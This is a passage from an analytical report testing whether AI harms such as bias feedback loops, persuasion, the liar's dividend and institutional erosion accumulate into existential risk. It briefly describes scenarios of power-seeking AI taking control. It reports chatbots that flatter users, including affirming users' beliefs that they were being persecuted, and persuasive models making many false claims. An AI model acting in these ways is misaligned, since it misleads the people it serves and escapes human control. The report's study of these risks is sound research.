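| "Going out with a whimper" | Pursuit of measurable goals instead of real ones | No | People can no longer steer society | Yes |
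| "Going out with a bang" | Dependence on automation and the influence of AI systems | Probably | Sudden, permanent loss of control | Yes |
| Existential risk factors | Possibly nothing | Depends on the catastrophe | Any existential catastrophe | No |
| Structural risk | Dangerous incentives, though these can also appear suddenly | Often | Any harm, from one death to nuclear war | No |
| Boring apocalypses | Vulnerability and exposure from any source | Yes, but it can be minor | Extinction or a permanent loss of potential | No |

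### Hard cases

The speed of a catastrophe does not determine whether it ends in extinction or in a permanently low quality of life. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this point in a reply to Vredenburgh, who had distinguished between those two outcomes and also between decisive and accumulative risks. For example, a sudden nuclear war might leave survivors who could barely feed themselves, and AI systems might gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once.

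Cappelen and colleagues call the slow gathering of power an accumulative risk, since the danger builds up over time. Kasirzadeh's definition is narrower because it requires that smaller disruptions weaken society. One way to apply it is to imagine the final blow striking society as it was before the build-up began. The risk is accumulative if that society would have survived, because the collapse then depended on the weakening, and decisive if it would have collapsed anyway, however long the preparations took. By this test, AI systems that spent decades acquiring weapons powerful enough to destroy a healthy society would pose a decisive risk.

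The MISTER scenario is harder to classify because a cyberattack on power grids across three continents sets off the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh writes elsewhere in the paper that "a modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but this attack is enormous. The classification depends on how a healthier society would have coped with the same attack, which the scenario leaves open.

The answer can also be a matter of degree. In the earlier illustration, where social harms raised *c* from 0.1% to 1%, nine-tenths of the risk is due to the weakening, and "accumulative" is a reasonable description. If an attack were so severe that *c* was 90% in a healthy society and 95% in a weakened one, the weakening would account for only about a twentieth of the risk. The calculation leaves out the fact that, in the MISTER scenario, years of poor security also helped make the attack possible.

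A nuclear war between the United States and China over AI is also hard to classify. Cappelen and colleagues point out that rivalry over the technology could cause such a war before anyone had built a powerful AI system. The war would be sudden, and Vredenburgh classes nuclear war as decisive, but it does not fit Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, in which the AI system itself causes the disaster. It is not accumulative either, unless earlier harms had made society less able to survive it. The war is a structural risk and the rivalry is an existential risk factor, so Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses do not cover every way AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe.

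### Where to intervene

Distinguishing decisive from accumulative risk is most useful for deciding where to intervene. If the final event does most of the damage, the priority is to prevent it, and Kasirzadeh recommends international controls on advanced AI like those on nuclear weapons. If the earlier weakening matters more, it may be better to repair institutions and prepare for emergencies, since nobody can foresee every shock.

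These measures would not work equally well against the other dangers. Backup generators and trusted emergency services would help a society survive a blackout, but they would not stop an AI race from leading to nuclear war. Restraint by one country might not stop it either, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe favour norms and institutions that change the behaviour of all competitors together. Against gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting what AI systems may own and taxing AI revenue to support human participation in important work. They expect such limits to be mainly temporary, because companies and countries would gain so much by avoiding them.

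One decision can contribute to several of these risks. If an electricity company lets AI run its grid and stops training human operators, a failure becomes harder to repair, which makes society less resilient. People also lose some influence over a service they need, and a power-seeking AI system could gain control more easily. Keeping enough trained people to run the grid by hand would reduce all of these risks, but it would cost money every year, and Christiano warns that reducing society's dependence on automation on a large scale might be very expensive.

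## Whether bias in automated decisions lasts and spreads

AI ethics researchers have studied bias for longer than any other harm, which makes it a good test of the first three premises. Bias here means a systematic error, such as software that keeps rating foreign applicants as riskier than they are. The Dutch benefits scandal and the tests of face-analysis software leave little doubt that AI systems can be biased, as premise 1 requires. Premise 2 also requires the bias to last, because an error that people notice and correct within a year does not accumulate. Bias could last if biased decisions produced misleading evidence that seemed to support them, if people adopted the bias themselves, or if nobody offered its victims a second chance.

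### Decisions that create their own data

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where officers should patrol. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated police in Oakland, California, using a product called PredPol to look for drug crime. The software kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, which the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes as predominantly Black, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why this happens.

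Their simplest model has one police officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Nobody records what happened in the other neighbourhood.

Suppose that a visit to either neighbourhood has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime, but the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B because police used to patrol A more. Over 1,000 days, the officer visits A about 600 times and finds 60 crimes, and visits B about 400 times and finds 40. The urn now holds 120 balls for A and 80 for B. The new data seem to confirm that A has 60% of the crime, although the neighbourhoods are identical. In practice, A's share of the balls varies randomly before it settles,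 but it would settle on the correct 50% only by luck.

A small difference in crime rates has a more extreme effect. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer will eventually patrol only B. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of balls for the two neighbourhoods, and *p* and *q* their crime rates. Then:

chance that the next recorded crime is in B = (*b* × *q*) / (*a* × *p* + *b* × *q*)

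With equal numbers of balls, the chance that a new ball is B's is 52.4%, which is B's true share of the crime. But if B already has 60% of the balls, it gets 62.3% of the new ones, so its share keeps rising. The formula includes past patrols as well as crime, and each day's patrols depend on the result.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, it takes about 1.4 million visits, on average, before B receives two-thirds of the patrols. Larger differences and more frequent crimes shorten the wait. Ensign and colleagues ran 1,000-day simulations using estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods. All the patrols ended up in one neighbourhood, though it should have received 56.7% of them.

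The loop is much weaker if police also learn about crime from residents, who can report it whether or not an officer is nearby. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries are weighted equally, then with the rates of 10% and 11%, B receives 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. This balancing feedback works well only if people in both neighbourhoods report crime equally reliably, and Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that they don't.

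A technical remedy can also prevent the runaway loop, as long as someone knows about the loop and wants to fix it. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, leaving out 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B cancels the effect of the extra patrols. In simulations, this kept PredPol's recommendations close to the correct proportions without any change to the program.

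Hiring software can create a similar loop. An employer learns how well people work only after hiring them, so an employer who wrongly rejects a whole group never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. Those decisions then become training data for the next version of the software.

### People who absorb a system's bias

Replacing a biased system would not undo all its effects if its users had become more biased themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used experiments with 1,401 people to test whether interacting with biased AI makes people more biased.

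In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

Another 50 people then did the same task with the AI. Beforehand, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they judged a group of faces, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers became more biased over time. These were "more sad" in 56.3% of all 300 trials and 61.4% of the last 50. The change from 49.9% to 56.3% was large by the usual statistical standard, at 0.84 standard deviations. People who saw answers from other humans instead showed no significant change.

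The AI exaggerated the bias because its training data were inconsistent. The first group of people was right only 63% of the time, so the AI could predict their answers better by favouring the more common one. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with the same three-point tilt towards "more sad", its bias stayed at three points, but when they used random answers with that tilt, it chose "more sad" every time. This suggests that AI amplifies bias most where human judgement is least reliable.

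People also changed their answer in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person disagreed.

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the images showed white men. They asked 100 people to choose which of six faces was most likely a financial manager's, before and after seeing some of these images. The share who chose a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, but it did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

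These experiments show that bias can pass from people to AI and on to other people. However, Glickman and Sharot did not train a second AI on the more biased answers, so they did not test whether the bias would keep growing with each round. They also did not determine how long the effect lasts. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates about as much as a biased one distorted them. But participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them, which would make its effect harder to correct.

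### The same refusal everywhere

Someone unfairly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another. This protection is weaker if employers all use the same software, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed the problem mathematically in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring system may look like the best choice to each decision-maker, but it leads them all to make the same errors and can leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would.

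Later measurements suggest that using different models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so as models improve, mistakes across society could become rarer but more alike.

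Copies of one model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model. If *n* forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, they are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent forecasters, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together, the ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% that one copy got right alone.

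Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which 20 firms had the same vacancy and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If the firms' choices were unrelated, only about 0.3% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

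That 20% does not measure bias, because firms that all judged the applicants perfectly would also choose the same people. The estimates of shared error are uncertain too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that the estimated shared error can almost disappear when analysts change which models and questions they include, or how much agreement they expect from independent models. For example, the 33% comparison assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. A monoculture also does not necessarily harm applicants on average. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that about as many people would find work, and those with offers would have more to choose from.

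For premise 2, the main danger is that monoculture could keep mistakes from being corrected. If one employer wrongly rejects someone and another hires them, their work is evidence of the mistake. If every employer relies on similar software and rejects the same person, nobody gets that evidence. Monoculture would then strengthen the data feedback in hiring, though simulations and multiple-choice tests cannot establish how often this happens.

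### From biased software to a political crisis

The Dutch benefits scandal is the best-documented case of biased automation contributing to a political crisis, but many of its causes predated the software. Benefit fraud became a prominent political issue in the Netherlands in the 1980s and 1990s. The childcare scheme began in 2005, and the government made its enforcement much harsher from 2011, two years before the tax office introduced the risk classification model. The law did not let officials reduce a repayment in proportion to the mistake, and the highest administrative court repeatedly upheld this. Families who had forgotten a signature would therefore have faced ruinous bills even if the software had detected mistakes perfectly.

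Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, the tax office investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality, according to Amnesty International. Some civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

The model contributed by choosing whom to check, with a bias against people without Dutch citizenship. It may also have created a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing, because it learned from officials' past decisions and kept learning from new cases. If officials had checked foreigners more often, they would have found more of the foreigners' mistakes, and the model would have rated foreigners as riskier. It is unclear how much this loop contributed.

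There is better evidence that the harm spread through government. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, found that agencies made the damage worse by sharing unsupported risk scores and unlawfully processed data. It held all three branches of government responsible because the cabinet and parliament had produced bad laws, government agencies had broken the law, and the administrative courts had ignored devastating results they knew about. Members of parliament and journalists had also pushed for a tougher approach to fraud.

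The institutions that should have corrected the problem therefore helped sustain it. In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The affair attracted wide public attention in 2018, but parliament did not appoint a committee to investigate until July 2020. The committee published its report in December, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

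Estimates of the number of victims depend partly on whom they include. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the tax office wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters. The compensation scheme's total is more than 43,000, including 14,805 parents who failed an initial check but were recognised after a fuller assessment. Either the initial check missed many real victims or, if NRC's sources are right about mistaken payments, the fuller assessment was sometimes too generous.

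Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000, according to the finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*, 2026). By the end of 2025 the repair operation had cost about €6.9 billion, including just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation, according to the government's answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Courts had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines for making decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. Another 8,703 objections were still waiting. The government hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. When members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a number.

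The wider benefits system has changed less than the inquiry wanted. The inquiry warned that the patterns behind the scandal persisted and recommended abolishing the system, but it was still due to pay out about €22 billion in 2026, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

Premise 3 depends on whether the scandal left Dutch society less able to cope with a shock. The inquiry concluded that a government that does not see people "loses trust", as quoted in DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). This judgement is plausible, but it is not a measurement. The cabinet resigned during the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes it hard to separate the scandal's effect on trust from the pandemic's. The resignation could be a sign of political damage or of a parliament that could still hold a government to account.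 More than 6 million households still rely on the benefits system, so the state kept working, but that does not show how people would respond to official instructions in an emergency.

### When bias fades

Companies reduced bias sooner in face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit named the three companies whose products they had tested. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the products again in 2019, all three companies had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had high error rates for the same group. This difference suggests that publicity, and not just general technical progress, led to the improvement.

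The auditors had advantages that the parents in the Netherlands lacked. They could test the products from outside, using photographs whose correct answers they already knew. The companies risked embarrassment and lost sales if they did nothing, and each could correct its product for all its customers at once, so a monoculture can spread a correction as efficiently as a mistake. The Dutch tax office, by contrast, kept the workings of its model secret and needed to recover money to justify its fraud detection. Parents could not switch to another tax office. A better model would have protected future applicants, but it could not have restored the homes that people had already lost.

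Bias is most likely to accumulate when a system's decisions determine what evidence its operators see, when the human judgements in its training data are unreliable, and when the people it harms cannot challenge it or go elsewhere. It is more likely to fade when outsiders can check the results independently and the organisation responsible has something to lose by ignoring them. Policing, hiring and welfare often lack these safeguards, partly because nobody has a list of correct answers to test the decisions against. Bias in these areas could last for years, as it did in the Netherlands. But premise 2 also requires different harms to make one another worse across a whole society, and the evidence on bias does not show this.

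## Manipulation, trust in information and the weakening of institutions

Kasirzadeh's argument depends on harms that make one another worse. The most likely candidate is a sequence in which AI persuades or deceives people, they lose trust in information that everyone used to share, and institutions that rely on that information, including courts, elections and newspapers, work less well. In the 2040 scenario, this sequence helps turn a blackout into riots. Each step requires separate evidence, because AI could be very persuasive without making anyone distrustful, and people could distrust the news while the courts kept working.

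### How persuasive chatbots are

Li and colleagues reserve the word "manipulation" for influence that exploits someone's weaknesses or hides its purpose, and they point out that people can benefit from changing their minds for good reasons. The large experiments measure persuasion, so they indicate how much power a manipulator could have, but not how often anyone uses it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes and then rated it again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated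 that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

In these experiments, giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to the effect, although many people have feared that AI would study each voter and tailor its message. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6.

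But the models' claims were often wrong. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but not more persuasive. If so, a model could be just as persuasive using only true claims, provided it had enough of them.

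*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary members of the public. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 8.2 points further than members of the public.

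The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294-word replies in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

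AI can also persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. After a conversation with AI, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. A propagandist who wanted action might therefore do better to mobilise supporters than to try to convert opponents.

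Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone whose opinions they had measured, and 2,782 people rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

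Premise 2 requires harms to persist, so it matters whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Suppose each conversation moves a person 10 points and 40% of any shift survives a month. Someone who had one conversation a month would be 10 points from their starting view after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, but would never get beyond about 16.7. The true ceiling could be higher, because the later follow-up suggests the last part of the effect fades slowly, or lower, if people tire of the argument or hear the other side. Nobody has run the experiment for long enough to measure this ceiling.

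### From experiments to elections

There was little sign that deepfakes misled voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections, although many commentators had expected them to. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated around that year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. The deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

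Counts like these do not measure votes, but they are consistent with older research on false news. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites work from 2017 finding that fabricated stories mostly reach people who already agree with them and change few minds. *Echoes of Doubt* reports that people also encounter misinformation online less often than most of us assume, although many worry about it.

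Chatbots have become better at persuasion since 2024. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four of them with a real campaign video in August 2025. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that American state colleges charge local residents. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. An earlier study in a similar setting, with an older model, found no significant difference. But the chatbots had more time to make their case, since the video lasted at most a minute and a typical conversation included more than 600 words from the chatbot. None of the chatbots refused to argue for the side the researchers assigned.

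Chen and colleagues also found that facts are not always the best tactic. The instruction to use information had worked very well in the *Science* experiments, but it reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7.

The experimenters paid participants to sit through a long political conversation, which a campaign cannot do for every voter. The average effect on an electorate is the share of voters who have the conversation multiplied by the effect that remains on election day. If 5% of voters had one the day before the vote and it moved them 12.9 points, average opinion would move about 0.6 points. If they had it ten months earlier and 1.9 points remained, average opinion would move about 0.1 points. Even 0.6 points could matter in a close race, unless the other side was doing the same.

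Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. More people may therefore have such conversations. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect. However, platforms can block automated accounts, and most people have limited interest in politics. Nobody has yet shown that AI persuasion decided an election. The experiments show that the means of persuasion exist, which is enough to make premise 1 plausible here, but they do not show widespread harm.

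### Distorted beliefs in everyday conversations

Even outside political campaigns, a chatbot that agrees too readily can strengthen a user's existing false belief without anyone intending it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

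The researchers count a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs about reality less accurate, leads them to make value judgements that are not truly their own, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to do these things. They used Claude itself to classify the conversations.

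| What they measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in a crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
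| The same, in conversations about health, or about society and culture | about 5% each |
| The same, in conversations about software development | less than 1% |

The worst cases are a small share of conversations, but there are many of them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. In some conversations of this kind, the chatbot assured users over dozens of messages that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. A separate category covers conversations that could distort what people did. In some of these, the chatbot wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, and some users later regretted sending messages it had drafted.

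These rates could be too high or too low. People who act on bad advice may never return to mention it, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low. The classifier was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale it could confuse "moderate" with "severe" and still meet that standard. Such errors could greatly distort the rate of severe cases, because that category contains fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

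Two further findings bear on premise 2. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the kinds of people submitting ratings may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than others. Developers use human ratings in training, so a model could learn to give the flattering answers that people like and earn more good ratings, which would reinforce the behaviour. The researchers found that a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer, but they did not show that the full feedback loop was occurring.

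### The precedent of social media

Social media is an obvious place to look for the possible effects of years of repeated use. Li and colleagues compare a social media feed with a chatbot at each step of a loop in which the service observes a user, infers something about them, adapts what it presents, influences them and then observes the response. A feed learns from clicks and how long someone looks at a post, while a chatbot learns from what people tell it about their worries and plans, and can ask for more.

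The bigger difference is that a chatbot can use this information to write a new answer to a user's latest objection, whereas a feed mostly chooses among posts that other people have written. If the chatbot has a memory, a mistaken assumption from one conversation can affect the next. Many people also use one chatbot for work, shopping and personal problems, so what it learns about a person's fears in one role could influence its advice in another. Li and colleagues infer that the loop may be tighter than in social media, but they call this a hypothesis.

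Li and colleagues draw fairly limited conclusions from research on social media. People who receive approval for posts expressing moral outrage become more likely to express it again, which shows that feedback can change behaviour. But the relationship between social media and well-being varies from one teenager to another, and is positive for some. Li and colleagues use social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate, and do not claim that chatbots will have the same effects. They describe their own central example as "an illustrative risk scenario, not evidence that such a trajectory occurs in every system".

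The few longer chatbot trials cited have mixed results. In one, three weeks with a flattering chatbot changed how people sought advice and made them less satisfied with real social contact. In another, four-week trial, the kind of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they might have been unhappier to begin with. Both trials followed individuals for a month at most, while premise 3 is about whole societies over many years.

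### When real evidence becomes easy to deny

AI could also damage trust without persuading anyone of a falsehood. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

Lawyers and politicians already try to discredit recordings and images by claiming they may be fake. Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes, according to the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking Liar's Dividend*. A former Spanish foreign minister called images of police violence in Catalonia "fake photos". In a trial, such a claim can be useful even if the judges reject it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander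 who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the voice.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the dividend as a probability. A genuine recording is easier to deny if fakes are more common among recordings that look like it. One remedy is for cameras to attach a digital signature that proves where a recording came from. For a recording without a signature:

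deniability = unsigned fakes / all unsigned recordings

Suppose 90 of every 100 recordings are genuine and none carries a signature. A politician can then claim that a damaging recording has a 10% chance of being fake. Now suppose 80 of the genuine recordings carry signatures. Nobody can plausibly deny those, but the unsigned recordings now consist of 10 genuine ones and 10 fakes, so the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises to 50%. Signing protects most genuine evidence but makes the rest easier to dismiss, which could include a video that a bystander took on an old phone.

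Experiments have produced mixed results on whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) found that politicians gained support by falsely calling a written report of a scandal misinformation, but that the tactic was largely ineffective against video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find an effect for video. In that study, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, were shown real footage of one of two American politicians with slurred speech, along with an allegation of drunkenness. Some then read a statement that the video was a deepfake, and others read an apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1, compared with about 3.0 for both after an apology.

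The choice of comparison may explain much of the disagreement. In their video experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with saying nothing, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology that acknowledged the video. An apology may itself lower a politician's standing. Grohmann and colleagues found that only about a sixth of the lie's advantage came from making people more willing to think the video was fake.

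Neither group found that a false claim of fakery reduced general trust in the media. People who thought the genuine video was fake trusted the media less, but they may have been distrustful already. So the liar's dividend can help one person escape blame, but the experiments do not show that it reduces trust more widely. But they tested a single claim, and voters who heard such claims every week for years might react differently.

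### Whether people stop believing true news

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about trust. It reports a field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, in which 17,199 readers took one of two quizzes in early 2025. One group tried to pick out the AI-made pictures from three pairs and got only 28% right. The other group answered a question about where real news pictures came from.

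The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It reduced their trust in social media platforms and news outlets, including the newspaper itself, by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

Yet the same readers made 2.5% more visits to the newspaper's website over the next three days. After five months they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to have kept their subscriptions, a drop of about a third in cancellations. Campante and colleagues' explanation is that fakes make every news source less reliable, but a careful newspaper loses less than its competitors because it can check what it publishes. Readers may therefore need the newspaper more even though they trust it slightly less.

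This is the kind of balancing feedback that premise 2 assumes is too weak, but it did not reach everyone. About 94% of the participants were subscribers, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. The experiment cannot rule out that people without a newspaper they trust would respond to the same worry by giving up on news altogether.

The worry also seems to fade. The researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 readers in February 2026 and found no remaining effect of the quiz on concern about misinformation. Everyday exposure might keep renewing the worry, since people encounter AI pictures far more often than they take quizzes. Grohmann and colleagues cite research in which awareness of misinformation made people doubt accurate information as well, so repeated warnings about fakes could also do some harm.

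### What AI does inside institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the boldest case that AI weakens institutions such as the rule of law, universities, the free press and civic life. In their view, these institutions are strong because they can adapt while people still regard them as legitimate. This requires openness, cooperation, accountability and people inside the institution who are willing to question how it does things.

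Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages these qualities in three ways:

- It erodes expertise. For instance, a young lawyer who leaves research to a chatbot may never learn enough to notice its mistakes.
- It short-circuits decisions. An official who accepts a score or a drafted judgement skips the stage at which somebody would have had to give reasons and answer objections, as happened with the unexplained risk scores in the Dutch benefits scandal.
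- It isolates people. Someone who asks a machine instead of a colleague has one fewer relationship through which criticism and new ideas could travel.

Hendrix's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (2026), which introduces an interview with the two professors, explains that AI can weaken institutions even when nobody misuses it. Each use may save time, and the damage appears only once most of the staff work this way. The argument has the same structure as Kasirzadeh's, and the outcome it predicts is nearly as bad. The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) quotes its warning that without rules on AI "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution".

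One objection is that the decline in trust in institutions began before AI could have caused it. A review on the legal website Jotwell of the paper notes that polls have shown this trust falling year after year. AI might still speed up the decline, but showing this requires separating its effect from the existing trend.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who admires the paper, raises another objection. He thinks its title should say "generative" AI, because the criticism applies to current systems and not to every kind that people might build (Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*). If he is right, better design could remove some of the harm. A system that showed its evidence and sent doubtful cases to a person would leave more room for expertise and argument than one that only returned an answer.

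Hartzog and Silbey's account also needs a comparison with institutions that work without AI, which can be opaque and unaccountable too. In the Netherlands, human judges upheld demands for ruinous repayments for years. Some uses of AI might even help, for example by explaining their rights to people who cannot afford a lawyer. The warning applies to a world without rules, but courts, universities and newspapers can write rules for their own staff long before a parliament acts.

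Most importantly, they offer an argument about how institutions work, not a measurement. Researchers could test it by comparing courts or newsrooms that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, looking at how often they made errors, how quickly they corrected them, and whether their junior staff could still do the work without AI. The results would bear directly on premise 3, because an institution that cannot correct its errors in normal times is unlikely to cope with an emergency.

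Even if a study showed that AI content lowers trust, it would not show that the lost trust weakens institutions. That second step is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers have measured how far chatbots change opinions and how little an AI quiz changes trust in a newspaper, but none of these studies traced a loss of trust caused by AI to a court, an election or a public service that performed worse because of it. Hartzog and Silbey describe damage that starts inside institutions, when their own members rely on AI, and it could happen while the public's trust stayed high.

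## What sociology says about slow disasters and public resistance

Premise 2 is partly a claim about people, because harms from AI can pile up only if the people who could repair them don't notice them, get used to them, or try to repair them and fail. Researchers have studied all three failures, mostly in industrial accidents and environmental damage, and their work makes premise 2 more believable. But sociology also gives reasons to expect resistance, and American voters showed a good deal of it in November 2026.

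### Warnings that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into three disasters. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where waste from a coal mine slid onto a village school in 1966. Local people had complained about the waste tip beforehand.

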